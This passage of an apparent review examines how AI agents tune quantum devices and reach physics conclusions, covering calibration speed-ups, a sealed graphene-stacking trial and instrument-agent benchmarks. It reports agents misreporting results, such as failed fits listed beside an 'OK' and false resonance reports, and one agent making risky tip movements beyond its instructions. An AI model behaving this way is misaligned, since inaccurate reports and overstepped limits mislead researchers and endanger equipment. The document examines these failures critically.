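| King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (0 to 5) | 1 or 2 | 3 |
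| Kumar and colleagues (1 to 5) | No clear fit | 4 |
| Tobias and Wahab (1 to 5) | 2 | 3 |
| Le Houx (0 to 5) | 1 | 2, possibly 3 |

King, who led the development of early "robot scientists", defines Level 3 as closed-loop autonomy. The system selects and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates a model, but people define the question and the range of experiments. An agent that used each sweep to choose the next barrier voltage would fit this description well. Level 4 requires the system to formulate subsidiary questions and generate hypotheses, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the agent did this.

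Le Houx wrote a stricter scale for large X-ray and neutron facilities. Level 2, which Le Houx still counts as automation, covers systems that adjust an experiment in response to a simple number, as an autofocus does. The Sommer-Tanner current is a simple number, so an agent that only adjusted voltages to increase it would be at Level 2. If the agent responded to the shape of a whole plot, one could argue for Level 3, the lowest level that counts as autonomy. But Le Houx also expects a Level 3 system to compare its data with a physical simulation of the experiment, and neither EeroQ nor Conductor mentions one.

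These scales can place the same laboratory at different levels, even when it is well documented. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, plans and makes inorganic powders, analyses them with X-rays and uses the results to improve its recipes. Le Houx gives it as an example of Level 5, full autonomy, while Tobias and Wahab place it at Level 4. A level is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers also say which scale they are using and what the machine did.

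Laboratory systems also reached the middle of an autonomy scale decades ago. Tobias and Wahab date the first Level 3 system for separating chemicals to 1982. It analysed each attempt to separate a mixture and adjusted the solvents for the next. In 2020, a mobile robot carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, choosing them with a statistical search method. Kumar and colleagues point out that this was before laboratories began using language models as agents. The relevant question is therefore what a language model adds to systems like these.

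King recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and scientific significance, because a Level 3 system could make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produced trivial or incorrect work. Conductor's autonomy label could therefore be right even if the agent misjudged the electrons.

### The evidence that is missing

EeroQ and Conductor could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing a few pages of records:

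- The number of attempts, including rehearsals, abandoned runs and any attempts in which a person stepped in.
- The success rate, with a definition of success that the team chose before the runs began.
- The duration, measured from the prompt to the final result, with any pauses for human help marked.
- The logs, including the full prompt, the notes the agent received, every command, every plot and the agent's reading of it.
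- A comparison with a person and with a plain script on the same chip.

The number of attempts matters because people tend to announce the run that worked. Suppose an agent succeeds only 20% of the time. If its developers try ten times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

or 89%. They would probably have a successful run to announce even though the agent usually failed. Kumar and colleagues ask developers to report failed procedures, recovery attempts and human interventions for this reason.

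A success on the first and only attempt would be only slightly better evidence, since an agent with a 5% success rate would still manage that one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, a team would need 29 successes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The "multiple iterations" in the press release don't count as separate trials because they appear to be sweeps within one run on a chip that was already working. A fair trial would start again from the prompt, preferably with freshly loaded electrons.

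Developers can also report where an agent needs help. In the MIT work, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed routine measurements on a six-qubit chip by itself. According to The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says AI Agents May Make Great Quantum Lab Assistants*, it sometimes needed expert guidance when the signals were weak, noisy or physically ambiguous. Such a report is more useful to another laboratory than a level on a scale because it indicates which measurements still need a person nearby.

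Volk and Abolhasani recommend that reports of duration separate what a system did from what it could do in theory. One of their own set-ups could take 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed, but took only about 100 when it was used to study slower reactions. They also recommend testing precision by repeating a condition with other conditions in between, because consecutive repeats can bias the estimate.

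The comparison with a script is the most important, and on an easy task the script would be hard to beat. Suppose the chip holds electrons, the signal is clear and pinch-off lies somewhere between −9 and −1 volts, the range EeroQ swept on Wonder Lake. A script can measure the current at the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the edge and repeat. After seven measurements, the remaining range is

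8 volts / 2⁷ ≈ 0.06 volts.

A language model could hardly improve on that. A useful comparison would therefore include faults: an empty sensor, a barrier range that misses pinch-off, uncancelled crosstalk or a packet that loses electrons halfway through. The team could test the agent and the script on each fault several times, without telling the agent which one to expect, and count how often each found the cause and recovered. The script should include the checks an experienced EeroQ engineer would normally add, since an agent can easily look impressive beside a weak script.

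## How much time agents save in tuning quantum devices

EeroQ and Conductor published no times for the April run, so Nick Farina's prediction that development "will be greatly accelerated" has to be judged on other evidence. The prediction holds only if agents tune devices faster than people do and tuning takes up a large part of development. An experiment on a 112-qubit superconducting chip provides decent evidence on the first point, but there is little evidence on the second.

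### The argument from scale

Conductor Quantum estimates that tuning one small device takes an afternoon and tuning ten takes several weeks. At one afternoon per working day, ten devices would take two weeks, so the estimate doesn't show that the work grows faster than the number of devices. But Conductor is right that nobody could calibrate 1,000 qubits by hand, even if the work grows only in proportion.

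A full set of single-qubit measurements takes up to 30 minutes per qubit, or about 50 hours for 100 qubits measured one after another, according to *Quantitative Rules for Parallel Calibration and Drift-Resilient Maintenance* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, 1,000 qubits would take 500 hours, or about three weeks without a break. Some settings need refreshing every few hours, so those on the first qubits would be out of date long before the last qubits were ready.

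This is an argument for automation, which doesn't have to involve an agent. Much of the time can be saved by measuring many qubits at once. Wu and colleagues found that the time per qubit follows

t = b + (T − b)/N,

where N is the number of qubits measured together, T is the time for one qubit alone, and b is the overhead that each extra qubit adds, such as preparing pulses and fitting data. However large N becomes, the gain cannot exceed T/b, which was about 29 for single-qubit measurements and 20 for two-qubit ones. If the whole 30-minute set behaved like this, 100 qubits would take about 2.2 hours and 1,000 about 18.

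Crosstalk between neighbouring qubits limits how much can run at once. On their 66-qubit chip, Wu and colleagues could drive every qubit at the same time with little loss of accuracy. For a common two-qubit operation, they had to keep the pairs under calibration at least four links apart. When the pairs were two links apart, the average error from imperfect control rose from 0.54% to 0.91%.

Measurements also showed that some settings drift faster than others. In one hour, drift in the strength of the two-qubit interaction used up 6.8% of the error allowed for that operation, while drift in the strength of the pulse that flips a qubit used up 0.03% of its allowance. A laboratory can therefore recalibrate the first setting often and the second rarely, and it doesn't need a language model to follow these rules.

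Conductor's argument for using agents as troubleshooters is stronger. If 4% of 1,000 qubits fail their routine, someone has to work out what is wrong with those 40, and an agent that could do this would save time that a script can't.

### How Vibe Calibration captured expert knowledge

Xu and colleagues set out to build an agent with this kind of judgment. They reasoned that experienced physicists know a good deal that isn't in any manual, such as what to try when a signal looks odd. They collected this knowledge in three phases.

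In the first, the agent worked on a single qubit with a fixed frequency. It wrote control code, ran measurements and plotted the results. An expert reviewed every plot and directed the next step. A language model then turned the approved work into "Skills", packages of instructions and commands that an agent can load as needed.

The second phase used a 16-qubit chip with adjustable qubit frequencies. The agent ran the Skills by itself and called a remote expert when it met an error it didn't recognise. After each repair, the language model added the solution to the Skills.

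In the third phase, the team moved the Skills to a 112-qubit chip of the same design. If something failed there, the Skills went back to the second phase for more work, and this continued until the agent could complete the job without help.

The main Skill is a decision tree with numerical tests. The table gives its central steps, where σ is the typical size of the noise.

| Step | What it finds | Test for accepting the result | If the test fails |
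|---|---|---|---|
| Readout scan | Frequency of the circuit that reads the qubit | Dip deeper than 3σ | Widen the scan or check the readout |
| Spectroscopy | Approximate frequency of the qubit | Peak higher than 3σ | Scan again or reject the peak |
| Drive for varying times | Whether this is the right transition | Oscillation speed changes by a factor of about 2 between drive strengths | Return to spectroscopy |
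| Drive at varying strengths | Pulse strength that flips the qubit | Fit explains over 90% of the variation, and the strength is within a set range | Keep the qubit out of later steps |
| Ramsey measurement | Exact frequency and dephasing time | Fit explains at least 90% of the variation | Reject the correction |

Chips with adjustable qubits need another step first, because each qubit's frequency depends on the magnetic flux through it. A program maps frequency against flux, traces the smooth curves in the map and picks the highest one that passes its tests. It sends doubtful curves to a person for review and needs approval before changing the hardware settings.

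The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code software running a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned the model on 120 decisions that an operator had approved, each with about 30 preceding messages. When given a new Skill for a different 16-qubit chip, this model followed it fully in five out of six sessions. The same base model, fine-tuned instead on almost 8,800 short facts and rules, kept reverting to the old procedure. Two fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models failed completely.

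### The 112-qubit run

The agent calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits in 4.7 hours. Checking the wiring and the shared signal lines took 1.2 hours, the qubit-by-qubit work took 3.1, and the final measurements and report took 0.4.

| | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the 112-qubit chip | 4.7 hours | 18–24 hours (estimate) |
| Time for 16 of its qubits | 0.6 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Qubits with a valid energy-relaxation time | 108 | 112 |
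| Median energy-relaxation time | 96.2 microseconds | 95.7 microseconds |
| Qubits with a valid dephasing time | 102 | 110 |
| Median dephasing time | 7.9 microseconds | 14.4 microseconds |

The advertised speed-up of 4 to 5 times comes from the first row, which relies on an estimate of the expert's time. The second row is better evidence because Xu and colleagues had the agent and one expert carry out the same sequence on the same hardware, using 16 randomly chosen qubits. The agent was 6.3 times faster, and its results agreed with the expert's within measurement uncertainty on 14 of the qubits. The two chose different readout strengths for the other two qubits, where the agent's choice gave slightly better results.

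The team attributes the speed-up to the agent working without pauses and diagnosing anomalies in under a second. A script also works without pauses, but the team did not time one. The agent measured qubits in groups of up to 28, and the team doesn't report whether the expert also measured them in groups. By Wu and colleagues' formula, measuring 28 qubits together makes simple single-qubit measurements about 14 times faster, so an expert working one qubit at a time would have been at a large disadvantage unrelated to AI.

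### What the agent did less well

The agent's median dephasing time, which is how long a qubit keeps a quantum combination of its states in step, was little more than half the expert's. The agent had not finely tuned the flux. When noise changes the flux by a small amount δ, the qubit's frequency shifts by approximately

Δf ≈ f′δ + ½f″δ²,

where f′ is the slope of the frequency curve and f″ its curvature. At the top of the curve the slope is zero, so small disturbances hardly matter. The expert set each qubit at this "sweet spot", while the agent stopped somewhere near it.

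Xu and colleagues attribute this to the choice of operating point, not a defect in the chip. They are right that the chip is not at fault, but anyone who wanted to compute with it would still have to finish the tuning. By the team's decay formula, a qubit with the agent's median values loses about three times as much to dephasing during a short wait as one with the expert's. The expert's extra care presumably took up some of the 18 to 24 hours, so the headline speed-up compares a quick job with a more thorough one. However, the 16-qubit comparison showed no significant difference in dephasing times, possibly because the sample was too small.

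The job was also only part of a full calibration. A quantum computer needs two-qubit operations, refined single-qubit operations and corrections for crosstalk, all of which the team leaves to future work.

The published transcript also shows how the agent tried to repair the 25 failed dephasing fits that it later listed beside an "OK". It guessed that the measurement had used the wrong range of delays and wrote a script to try a shorter range, but gave up when it could not get the script onto the laboratory's computer. Xu and colleagues blame the readout or hardware for the failed fits, and say that faults of this kind still need a person. Conductor expects agents to be most useful in this situation.

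Some results in the transcript differ from those in the main text. The transcript lists valid relaxation times for 103 qubits, with a median of about 70 microseconds, and valid dephasing times for 83. The main text gives relaxation times for 108 qubits, with a median of 96.2 microseconds, and dephasing times for 102. Xu and colleagues present the transcript as the record of the run described in the main text and do not explain the difference. They may have refitted the data or repeated some measurements later. If they repeated any, the 4.7 hours may not cover all the work behind the published results.

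### The human work before and during the run

Xu and colleagues report a few small human interventions in a run they describe as having "no human intervention". Someone reconnected cables by hand during the wiring check. In the transcript, an operator tells the agent to use the existing scripts instead of writing its own, and after the first measurement tells it to keep going. The second instruction probably did nothing except make the agent continue.

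Automated scripts had set the flux before the transcript begins. The team calls this stage time-consuming, and it is unclear whether the 4.7 hours include it.

The three phases of preparation must have taken much longer than the run, but the team gives no total. Each run saves between 13 and 19 hours compared with the estimate for manual work. If preparation took 400 hours of expert time, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would take 21 to 30 runs to save that much time. A laboratory that cools a new chip every month would reach that point in about two years, while one that recalibrates the same chip every day would reach it within about a month.

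Preparation can take much less time when the agent already has a good base to work from. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) needed only a few hours of expert time to develop a new protocol for an agent that measures the electrical properties of quantum devices.

Nvidia advises having an expert validate results from Ising before anyone uses them. If an expert also checked the results here, spending two minutes on each of 112 qubits, that would add 3.7 hours to a 4.7-hour run and reduce the speed-up over a 21-hour manual job from 4.5 times to 2.5.

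### From faster tuning to faster development

Even a large speed-up in calibration has a limited effect if most of the development time goes on other things. If calibration takes up a share p of a development cycle and becomes s times faster, the whole cycle becomes

G = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. The shares in this table are assumptions.

| Calibration's share of the cycle | Whole cycle, if calibration is 4.5 times faster | Whole cycle, if calibration takes no time |
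|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 times faster | 1.11 times faster |
| 30% | 1.30 times faster | 1.43 times faster |
| 60% | 1.88 times faster | 2.50 times faster |

At 30%, a ten-month cycle would shrink to a little under eight months, which is useful but far from Farina's "greatly accelerated". At 60%, it would take just over five months, and that description would be fair.

There seems to be no published figure for how much of a development cycle calibration takes up. The closest figures are for processors that were already running. Google's 2019 Sycamore processor needed about 36 hours of calibration when first cooled and 4 hours a day after that, or 17% of the day, according to *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019). An IBM machine was calibrated twice a day for about an hour and a half each time, or 13% of the day, under a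 schedule arranged for the experiment in *Measuring NISQ Gate-Based Qubit Stability Using a 1+1 Field Theory* (2022).

Eliminating Sycamore's daily calibration would have made the processor available for 24 hours a day instead of 20, or 1.2 times as much. Software was already scheduling Google's calibrations, so a speed-up measured against manual work wouldn't apply there.

The share may well be higher while a team is still developing a device. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms for Automated Calibration of Quantum Devices* (2025) estimates that calibrating 50 or more qubits by hand takes weeks or months. Google's Sycamore, with 53 working qubits, took a day and a half to calibrate. An agent's time savings would therefore look far larger when compared with tuning by hand than when compared with Google's process.

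An agent that tunes finished devices does not shorten the time needed to fabricate, package and wire a chip or to cool the refrigerator. *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (Mansfield, Echavarria and colleagues, 2025) describes installing a 20-qubit machine at a supercomputing centre near Munich. On-site assembly takes days or weeks and includes testing hundreds of microwave lines.

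The formula leaves out two ways an agent could save more time. It can work at night, so a job that would take an expert two or three working days could be finished by the next morning. It could also find a fault while the chip is still cold, which might save the team from warming the chip up, cooling it again and repeating the measurements.

### Nvidia's "days to hours"

Nvidia said at the launch of Ising that the calibration model lets agents cut calibration time "from days to hours". Quartz repeated the claim, attributing it to the company. Nvidia did not name the device, the number of qubits, or the method that took days. Its technical post from the same day gives scores for reading plots but no calibration times, and its July post on version 1.5 has no calibration times either.

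The companies that use Ising add little:

- Aegiq says that it cut weekly engineering time on its photonic computer to a third, in an account republished by The Quantum Insider. This is the only measured saving of the four, but Aegiq gives neither the hours nor the method behind it.
- IQM (2026), a Finnish maker of superconducting machines, says that its agents inspect many qubits at once and argues that checking them one by one cannot keep pace. It gives no times.
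- Diraq, an Australian company that makes spin qubits in silicon, says that manual calibration took a year of an expert's time and that it can now train calibration models in days. Training a model is a different job from calibrating a chip. Diraq also credits that result to models running on Nvidia hardware, and describes Ising as a newer addition.
- Q-CTRL cut communication delays between its controllers and graphics processors by a factor of 50, according to Quantum Computing Report's *Q-CTRL Integrates NVIDIA Ising to Scale Physics-Informed Quantum Autonomy* (2026). That speeds up the exchange of data and says little about how long a whole calibration takes.

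Nvidia's claim is still plausible. An agent in Beijing took 4.7 hours to do what takes two or three working days by hand. But it used a different model and made its decisions from numbers rather than pictures of plots, so its speed isn't evidence that Ising saves time. Google was already keeping a processor calibrated in four hours a day seven years before Ising came out.

### What carries over to electrons on helium

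The general method should carry over to EeroQ's hardware. Xu and colleagues suggest extending it to any hardware whose set-up can be written as a decision tree, and the steps of EeroQ's electron detection can be written that way. Silicon spin qubits are a closer comparison for EeroQ's hardware than superconducting qubits, and Diraq says experts usually spend hours labelling data and repeating sweeps to tune silicon spin qubits.

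The 4.5-fold speed-up is much less likely to carry over. The Beijing agent measured up to 28 qubits together and got a separate result for each, but Wonder Lake's 34 parallel sensors give only one combined reading. For an agent to tune them individually at the same time, each would need its own readout, which would require a different chip.

Averaging also sets a minimum time for each point. Under the assumptions used earlier for Wonder Lake, measuring one electron in one sensor takes about 140 seconds of averaging per point. A barrier sweep of 100 points would therefore take almost four hours, however quickly the agent made its decisions. A script that halved the search range at each step would need only seven points, cutting the time 14-fold to about 16 minutes.

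Helium chips may need retuning more often than the Beijing team's qubits, which would make automation more valuable. That team found that the median qubit frequency had drifted by only 85 kilohertz after three days. On helium, an operator may have to find the barrier voltage again after every loading. If EeroQ reloads its chips several times a day, even a modest time saving per loading would add up.

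EeroQ, though, still has to show that it can read an electron's spin, and it has to find out why the electron's motion loses its quantum state within nanoseconds. Its development therefore isn't yet mainly a matter of tuning qubits. An agent could run more of the experiments that investigate this loss, but if the solution is a new trap or a smoother helium surface, people will have to design it, build it and cool it down.

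## How to test whether an agent's conclusions about physics are sound

The agent that calibrated 108 qubits followed a decision tree, and anyone could check a result by measuring the same qubit again. Other questions in physics, such as whether a new material superconducts, take more judgement. A physicist has to choose the measurements, decide when there is enough evidence and rule out other explanations. An agent could run every measurement correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

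Whether a sensor holds electrons is an easy question of this sort. The staff who prepared the chip in April presumably expected a yes, so an agent that always answered yes would have looked just as good.

*Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (Bauer, Whalen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Delaware, shows how hard it is to judge an agent's conclusion from outside. The researchers gave an agent brief instructions and let it measure devices made of molybdenum disulfide, a very thin semiconductor, for up to six days at a time. It reported that an energy gap between two groups of electrons was 13 millielectronvolts. On a poorer device it found no reliable signal, skipped most of the remaining steps and reported the negative result. That report is encouraging, given how readily models report success. But the researchers do not describe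 any answer that an expert had fixed in advance, so their study doesn't establish how often such an agent is right. They also acknowledge that the agent mainly carried out and adapted workflows designed by experts.

### How physicists find the stacking order of graphene

In October 2026, Gomez and colleagues at Stanford University and the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory published a stricter test. They asked their agent, HERA, how the layers were arranged in two graphene devices, while an expert's answers stayed sealed.

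Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In a stack, each sheet sits in one of three sideways positions, A, B or C. The third sheet can line up with the first, which gives ABA or "Bernal" stacking, or take the remaining position, which gives ABC or "rhombohedral" stacking. With four layers, the candidates were ABAB, ABCA and ABCB. Physicists are particularly interested in rhombohedral graphene because it can superconduct. But Bernal stacking is more stable, and strain during fabrication can turn one into the other, so someone has to check the stacking in the finished device.

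The check uses a magnetic field, which makes the electrons travel in closed orbits. As the field B changes, the resistance rises and falls at equal steps of 1/B. Each type of orbit adds its own frequency to this pattern. Three-layer ABC graphene should have one frequency,

F = hn/4e,

where h is Planck's constant, n is the number of charge carriers per unit area and e is the electron's charge. ABA graphene should have two frequencies that add up to F.

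At the density HERA used for its main analysis, ABC should give 18.0 tesla, while ABA should give 15.7 and 2.3. The two high values differ by only 13%, and the density itself is uncertain by about 10%, so a single high frequency does not settle the question. The low one would, but it is hard to see. The number of oscillations between fields B₁ and B₂ is

N = F × (1/B₁ − 1/B₂).

HERA's main map covered 1.6 to 5 tesla, so the low frequency completed about one oscillation (2.3 × (0.625 − 0.2) ≈ 1), too few to detect.

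The data showed only one frequency, from which a careless analyst would have concluded ABC. HERA recorded the low frequency as unresolved, because its instructions count a feature as absent only if the measurement could have detected it. It then measured how fast the oscillations weakened as the device warmed, which gave an effective mass of 0.049 electron masses for the charge carriers. Theory predicted 0.060 for ABA and 0.11 for ABC, so HERA concluded ABA. The operator later asked for a finer map at lower fields, and the missing frequency appeared.

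### The sealed trial

HERA is Anthropic's Claude Code with tools for controlling the instruments and a knowledge base written by members of the laboratory. The knowledge base holds 29 measurement recipes totaling about 45,000 words, worked examples, 13 papers, and programs that predict the frequencies for each stacking order.

The expert, Aaron Sharpe, measured each device first and wrote down a stacking order and a level of confidence. Sharpe then sent the operator, Zachary Gomez, a cryptographic hash of the answer, which is a short code that does not reveal a file's contents but would be different if the file were changed. The team also removed words such as "benchmark" and "ground truth" from the agent's instructions to avoid signaling that this was a test. They committed in advance to publishing every session.

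HERA's answers matched Sharpe's in stacking order and confidence on both devices. The table includes four more sessions that the team ran on the four-layer device after the trial. The claim score is the expert's grade, from 0 to 1, for the agent's reasoning.

| Session | Written knowledge | Conclusion | Match with expert | Interventions before conclusion | Active hours | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
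| Trial, 3 layers, Fable 5 | Yes | ABA | Yes | 1 | 16.2 | 0.91 |
| Trial, 4 layers, Fable 5 | Yes | ABAB | Yes | 0 | 12.9 | 0.77 |
| Repeat, 4 layers, Fable 5 | Yes | ABAB | Yes | 0 | 14.4 | 0.85 |
| 4 layers, Opus 5 | Yes | ABAB | Order only, with lower confidence | 0 | 5.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 layers, Fable 5 | No | ABAB | Yes | 0 | 3.9 | 0.54 |
| 4 layers, Opus 5 | No | ABCA | No | 1 | 4.1 | 0.68 |

The operator intervened only once in the trial before HERA reached a conclusion, and did so at HERA's prompting. HERA detected that the leakage current through an electrode was rising faster than it should, although the voltage was within the permitted range, and paused to ask the operator. The reply came 11.4 hours later, after an overnight wait. Active hours exclude such waits. The three-layer session took 42.1 hours from start to finish. The language model cost between $100 and $265 per session.

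Gomez and colleagues say they froze the knowledge base on 19 August, before the first session, but they list that session as starting on 18 August. The discrepancy may just be a slip or a time-zone difference, since they also list the session as using the frozen version.

### What changed without the written knowledge

For the last two sessions in the table, the team removed the recipes, examples, papers and prediction programs, but left the agent the laboratory's analysis software, the equipment descriptions and the safety limits.

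Opus 5 then got the wrong answer. The device has two peaks in resistance near its neutral point, where it contains no net charge. Two peaks are normal for four-layer Bernal graphene, but Opus 5 mistook one of them for the neutral point. When the resistance there rose tenfold under an electric field, it took the increase as evidence against Bernal stacking.

Fable 5 reached the right answer and claimed strong confidence in it, but the expert judged two of its four lines of evidence wrong.

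All five sessions on this device misread the two peaks at first, because no recipe covered them. With the recipes, both models still based their conclusions on the oscillation frequencies, so the mistake didn't affect the stacking order they chose. The recipes made the Fable 5 sessions much longer, mostly because of extra preliminary sweeps and temperature measurements. Opus 5 stopped early even with the recipes and gave no reason, but it lowered its confidence.

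This comparison can't show which part of the knowledge base made the difference. The rules about evidence may have helped most, or the agent may have needed only the predicted frequencies. Each combination also had only one session, apart from the repeat with Fable 5.

### Grading the reasoning

To grade the reasoning, the team had a language model extract 151 claims from the six sessions and split them into 561 items. The expert marked each item correct, partly correct or wrong without being told which session it came from. The marking took 8 to 12 hours. The sessions without written knowledge lost most of their marks for interpreting data, while their decisions about what to measure were mostly sound.

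A second expert regraded 56 of the claims and was more lenient. The two experts agreed on 65% of the items they both scored, short of the 70% the team had predicted. Gomez and colleagues point out that under the second expert's marks, every session with the knowledge base still beat both sessions without it, but the narrowest gap was 0.804 to 0.802. The 0.802 was for Fable 5 without the recipes, which the first expert had scored at 0.525 on the same claims. Unlike the second expert, the first took off marks for poor data before considering the reasoning. So the verdict that Fable 5 was right for bad reasons depends partly on the grader.

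A correct conclusion also didn't guarantee the expert's trust. The three-layer session matched the sealed answer and had the highest claim score, but after reading its notebooks in full, the expert would still have checked every decision in a further session.

### Three hundred plans for one measurement

Live sessions use hours of refrigerator time, so the team also ran 300 offline replays with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In each replay, a model received the record of a four-layer session up to the point where the agent had to plan its main map of resistance against magnetic field and charge density. The model chose the ranges and the spacing of the points, and the replay ended there. Of the 300 replays, 239 produced a plan that a program could score. In almost all the others, the model requested another preliminary sweep.

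The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates whether the planned map could distinguish the stacking orders. Plans longer than eight hours scored zero. The knowledge base raised the average by 0.43, with gains ranging from 0.10 for Fable 5 to 0.81 for GPT-6 Sol. It also cut the median planned time from 5.5 hours to 4.4.

Much of this gain may come from the knowledge base's advice to space the measurements evenly in 1/B, which the scoring tends to favour. In 21 plans, a model without the knowledge base chose this spacing anyway, and those plans averaged 0.97, as good as the plans made with the knowledge base. The replays took no refrigerator time, but they test only how well a model plans a measurement, and a model with a good plan can still misread the results.

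### Finding superconductivity in another device

The team then switched to a different refrigerator and asked HERA to find superconductivity in two layers of graphene next to a layer of tungsten diselenide. The expert already knew that this device superconducted over a narrow range of settings, and spent a few hours writing a new recipe and descriptions of the device and equipment.

The first session took 22.7 hours and ten interventions, and reached no conclusion. The team then added the expected location of the superconducting region to the recipe. In the second session, HERA concluded that the device did not superconduct, but it had stopped searching just short of that region. After the operator pointed out that it had not used the full range of voltages, HERA found the superconductivity. The team revised the recipe again to tell the agent to cover the whole range before reporting a negative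 result.

HERA found superconductivity in three of the next four sessions, and the operator ended the other one early. In the last session, HERA ran all the measurements for 12.6 hours without intervention. It reported that superconductivity disappeared at 0.26 to 0.29 kelvin, compared with about 0.23 kelvin in a reference session run with the operator's help.

This shows that a laboratory can teach HERA a new procedure in days. The sealed trial is stronger evidence that HERA can reach an independent conclusion, because here the recipe gave the approximate location of the answer by the end. The same kind of false negative could occur with helium, where a barrier sweep over the wrong range can miss electrons.

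### Objections to the HERA trial

Two devices are too few to estimate how often HERA is right. Random guessing would match both sealed answers about 17% of the time (1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6). Both answers were Bernal, the more stable arrangement, so an agent that always chose the more stable arrangement would also have been right both times.

HERA's notebooks contain evidence for each conclusion, such as the mass measurement, which a lucky guess would not explain. But in three development sessions on another three-layer device, with the same instructions each time, an earlier model's answers varied between ABA and ABC. The team attributes this to a frequency too low to resolve on that device. If so, the agent should have reported each time that it couldn't tell ABA from ABC.

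A second worry is that Sharpe, who graded every session, also helped write HERA's recipes and supplied the sealed answers. If Sharpe misunderstood some feature of the oscillations, HERA could repeat the mistake and its answer would still match Sharpe's. The second grader is also a co-author. Anthropic, whose models HERA uses, funded the work, although the team says the company had no role in the design or in the decision to publish.

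The team partly answers this by describing the result as agreement with an expert, not as accuracy. Doctoral students also learn from the person who later checks their work. A student who agrees with the supervisor has learned the method, which is useful to the laboratory, but only an outsider can find errors the two share. Outsiders can look for such errors here because the team has published the data, transcripts and grades from the trial.

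### An agent that missed its own calibration error

An agent may also have to question its own earlier work. Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues studied this at MIT in *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), using defects in diamond whose spins respond to microwaves and can be read with a laser. Their agent had to find a suitable defect, measure how long its spin kept a quantum state and look for a carbon-13 nucleus nearby.

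In one 18.9-hour run, the agent saw a weak sign of such a nucleus and added a type of measurement that nobody had requested. The new data supported the presence of the nucleus, and the agent reported that it was likely but not certain.

In another run, the agent made a calibration error by applying a warning in its notes too broadly. The notes warned that a successful curve fit does not prove that a resonance exists, so the agent set the microwave frequency from the lowest measured point instead of a curve fit. This could leave the frequency slightly wrong and shift the later signals, but the agent did not consider that explanation until a person suggested it.

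Isogawa and colleagues turned the episode into a benchmark. They saved the project's files at five points and gave them to new agents in 1,200 runs. GPT-5.4 identified the possible calibration error in 7% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol identified it in 55% at its best setting. At one of the five points, none of the three models identified it in any of 240 runs.

More reasoning helped with that task but hurt on a simpler one. The agents had to decide whether each of 96 measurements contained a resonance, and 72 did not. GPT-5.5 reported a resonance in 15% of the empty measurements at the lowest reasoning setting and in 53% at the highest. It had the raw numbers as well as the plots, so difficulty reading images doesn't fully explain the bias towards success.

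When the prompt required the agent to calculate the expected signal first, false reports fell to 3.7% or less for every model and setting. A simple threshold on the depth of the dip classified all 96 correctly, although the researchers chose it after seeing the data.

An agent could easily do the same calculation for a helium chip. By the earlier estimate for Wonder Lake, 45 electrons in one sensor can change the voltage by at most 45 × 8.4 ≈ 380 nanovolts. If the agent expected a packet of 45 electrons and saw a signal ten times larger, it should suspect crosstalk.

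### What microscope agents have taught researchers

A year earlier, many agents struggled to operate an instrument at all. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 tasks on a microscope that maps surfaces with a fine tip. GPT-4o did best, succeeding on all three attempts at 65% of the tasks. Most of its errors were in the code it wrote. It also sometimes exceeded its instructions, which Mandal and colleagues called "sleepwalking". For example, it made risky movements of the tip when asked only to change the part that holds it.

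All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and basic instrument control has since become much more reliable. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) tested 105 versions of an agent for X-ray microscopes made by their employer, Zeiss. Almost every working version passed many of the simple tests, but most versions failed several of the long workflows. Using several cooperating agents helped GPT-4o in the 2025 study, but in the Zeiss tests it did not consistently help and used more computing.

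The Zeiss study also tested how well benchmark results carry over to new tasks. A statistical model trained on the results could predict fairly well how a new version would do on familiar tests, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.55 for unfamiliar tests. EeroQ therefore can't assume that the agent with the best results on other instruments will also be the best for helium.

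Hidden faults are a harder test than routine tasks. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), Cheng, Xu and colleagues used agents to prepare the tip of a microscope that can image individual atoms. The agent succeeded without help in two runs, which used different models and tips and took 71 and 116 minutes.

The team then deliberately bent a tip without telling the agent. The agent noticed strange spikes in the current and suggested that the tip had a second point, but never suspected a bend. It stopped after trying everything it could. In a later run, a motor jammed by itself. The agent thought the tip had moved off the crystal, and recovered only after a person told it about the jam and raised the motor's voltage.

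A human expert could not get a proper image with the bent tip either, so that fault may have been impossible to identify from the available data. Anyone who plants a fault should first check that a person can diagnose it from the same information the agent has.

### A test for the electron-on-helium laboratory

EeroQ and Conductor could run a more decisive test than the HERA trial, whose sealed answers about graphene were an expert's conclusions. On a helium chip, an engineer can set the correct answer by loading a sensor or leaving it empty, then confirm the sensor's state with a barrier sweep withheld from the agent.

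The table lists the four faults suggested earlier for comparing an agent with a script, plus a normal packet. Staff could set up each of these five conditions 12 times, in random order.

| Condition | How staff would create it | What the agent should report |
|---|---|---|
| Normal packet | Load the sensor as usual | Electrons present, with the correct pinch-off voltage |
| Unsuitable sweep | Load the sensor, but set the default barrier range entirely beyond pinch-off | Electrons present, after a wider sweep |
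| Lost electrons | Remove part of the packet after the agent's first sweep | Electrons present, but fewer than before |
| Empty sensor | Leave the Doors closed during loading | No electrons at the sensor, although the Reservoir holds some |
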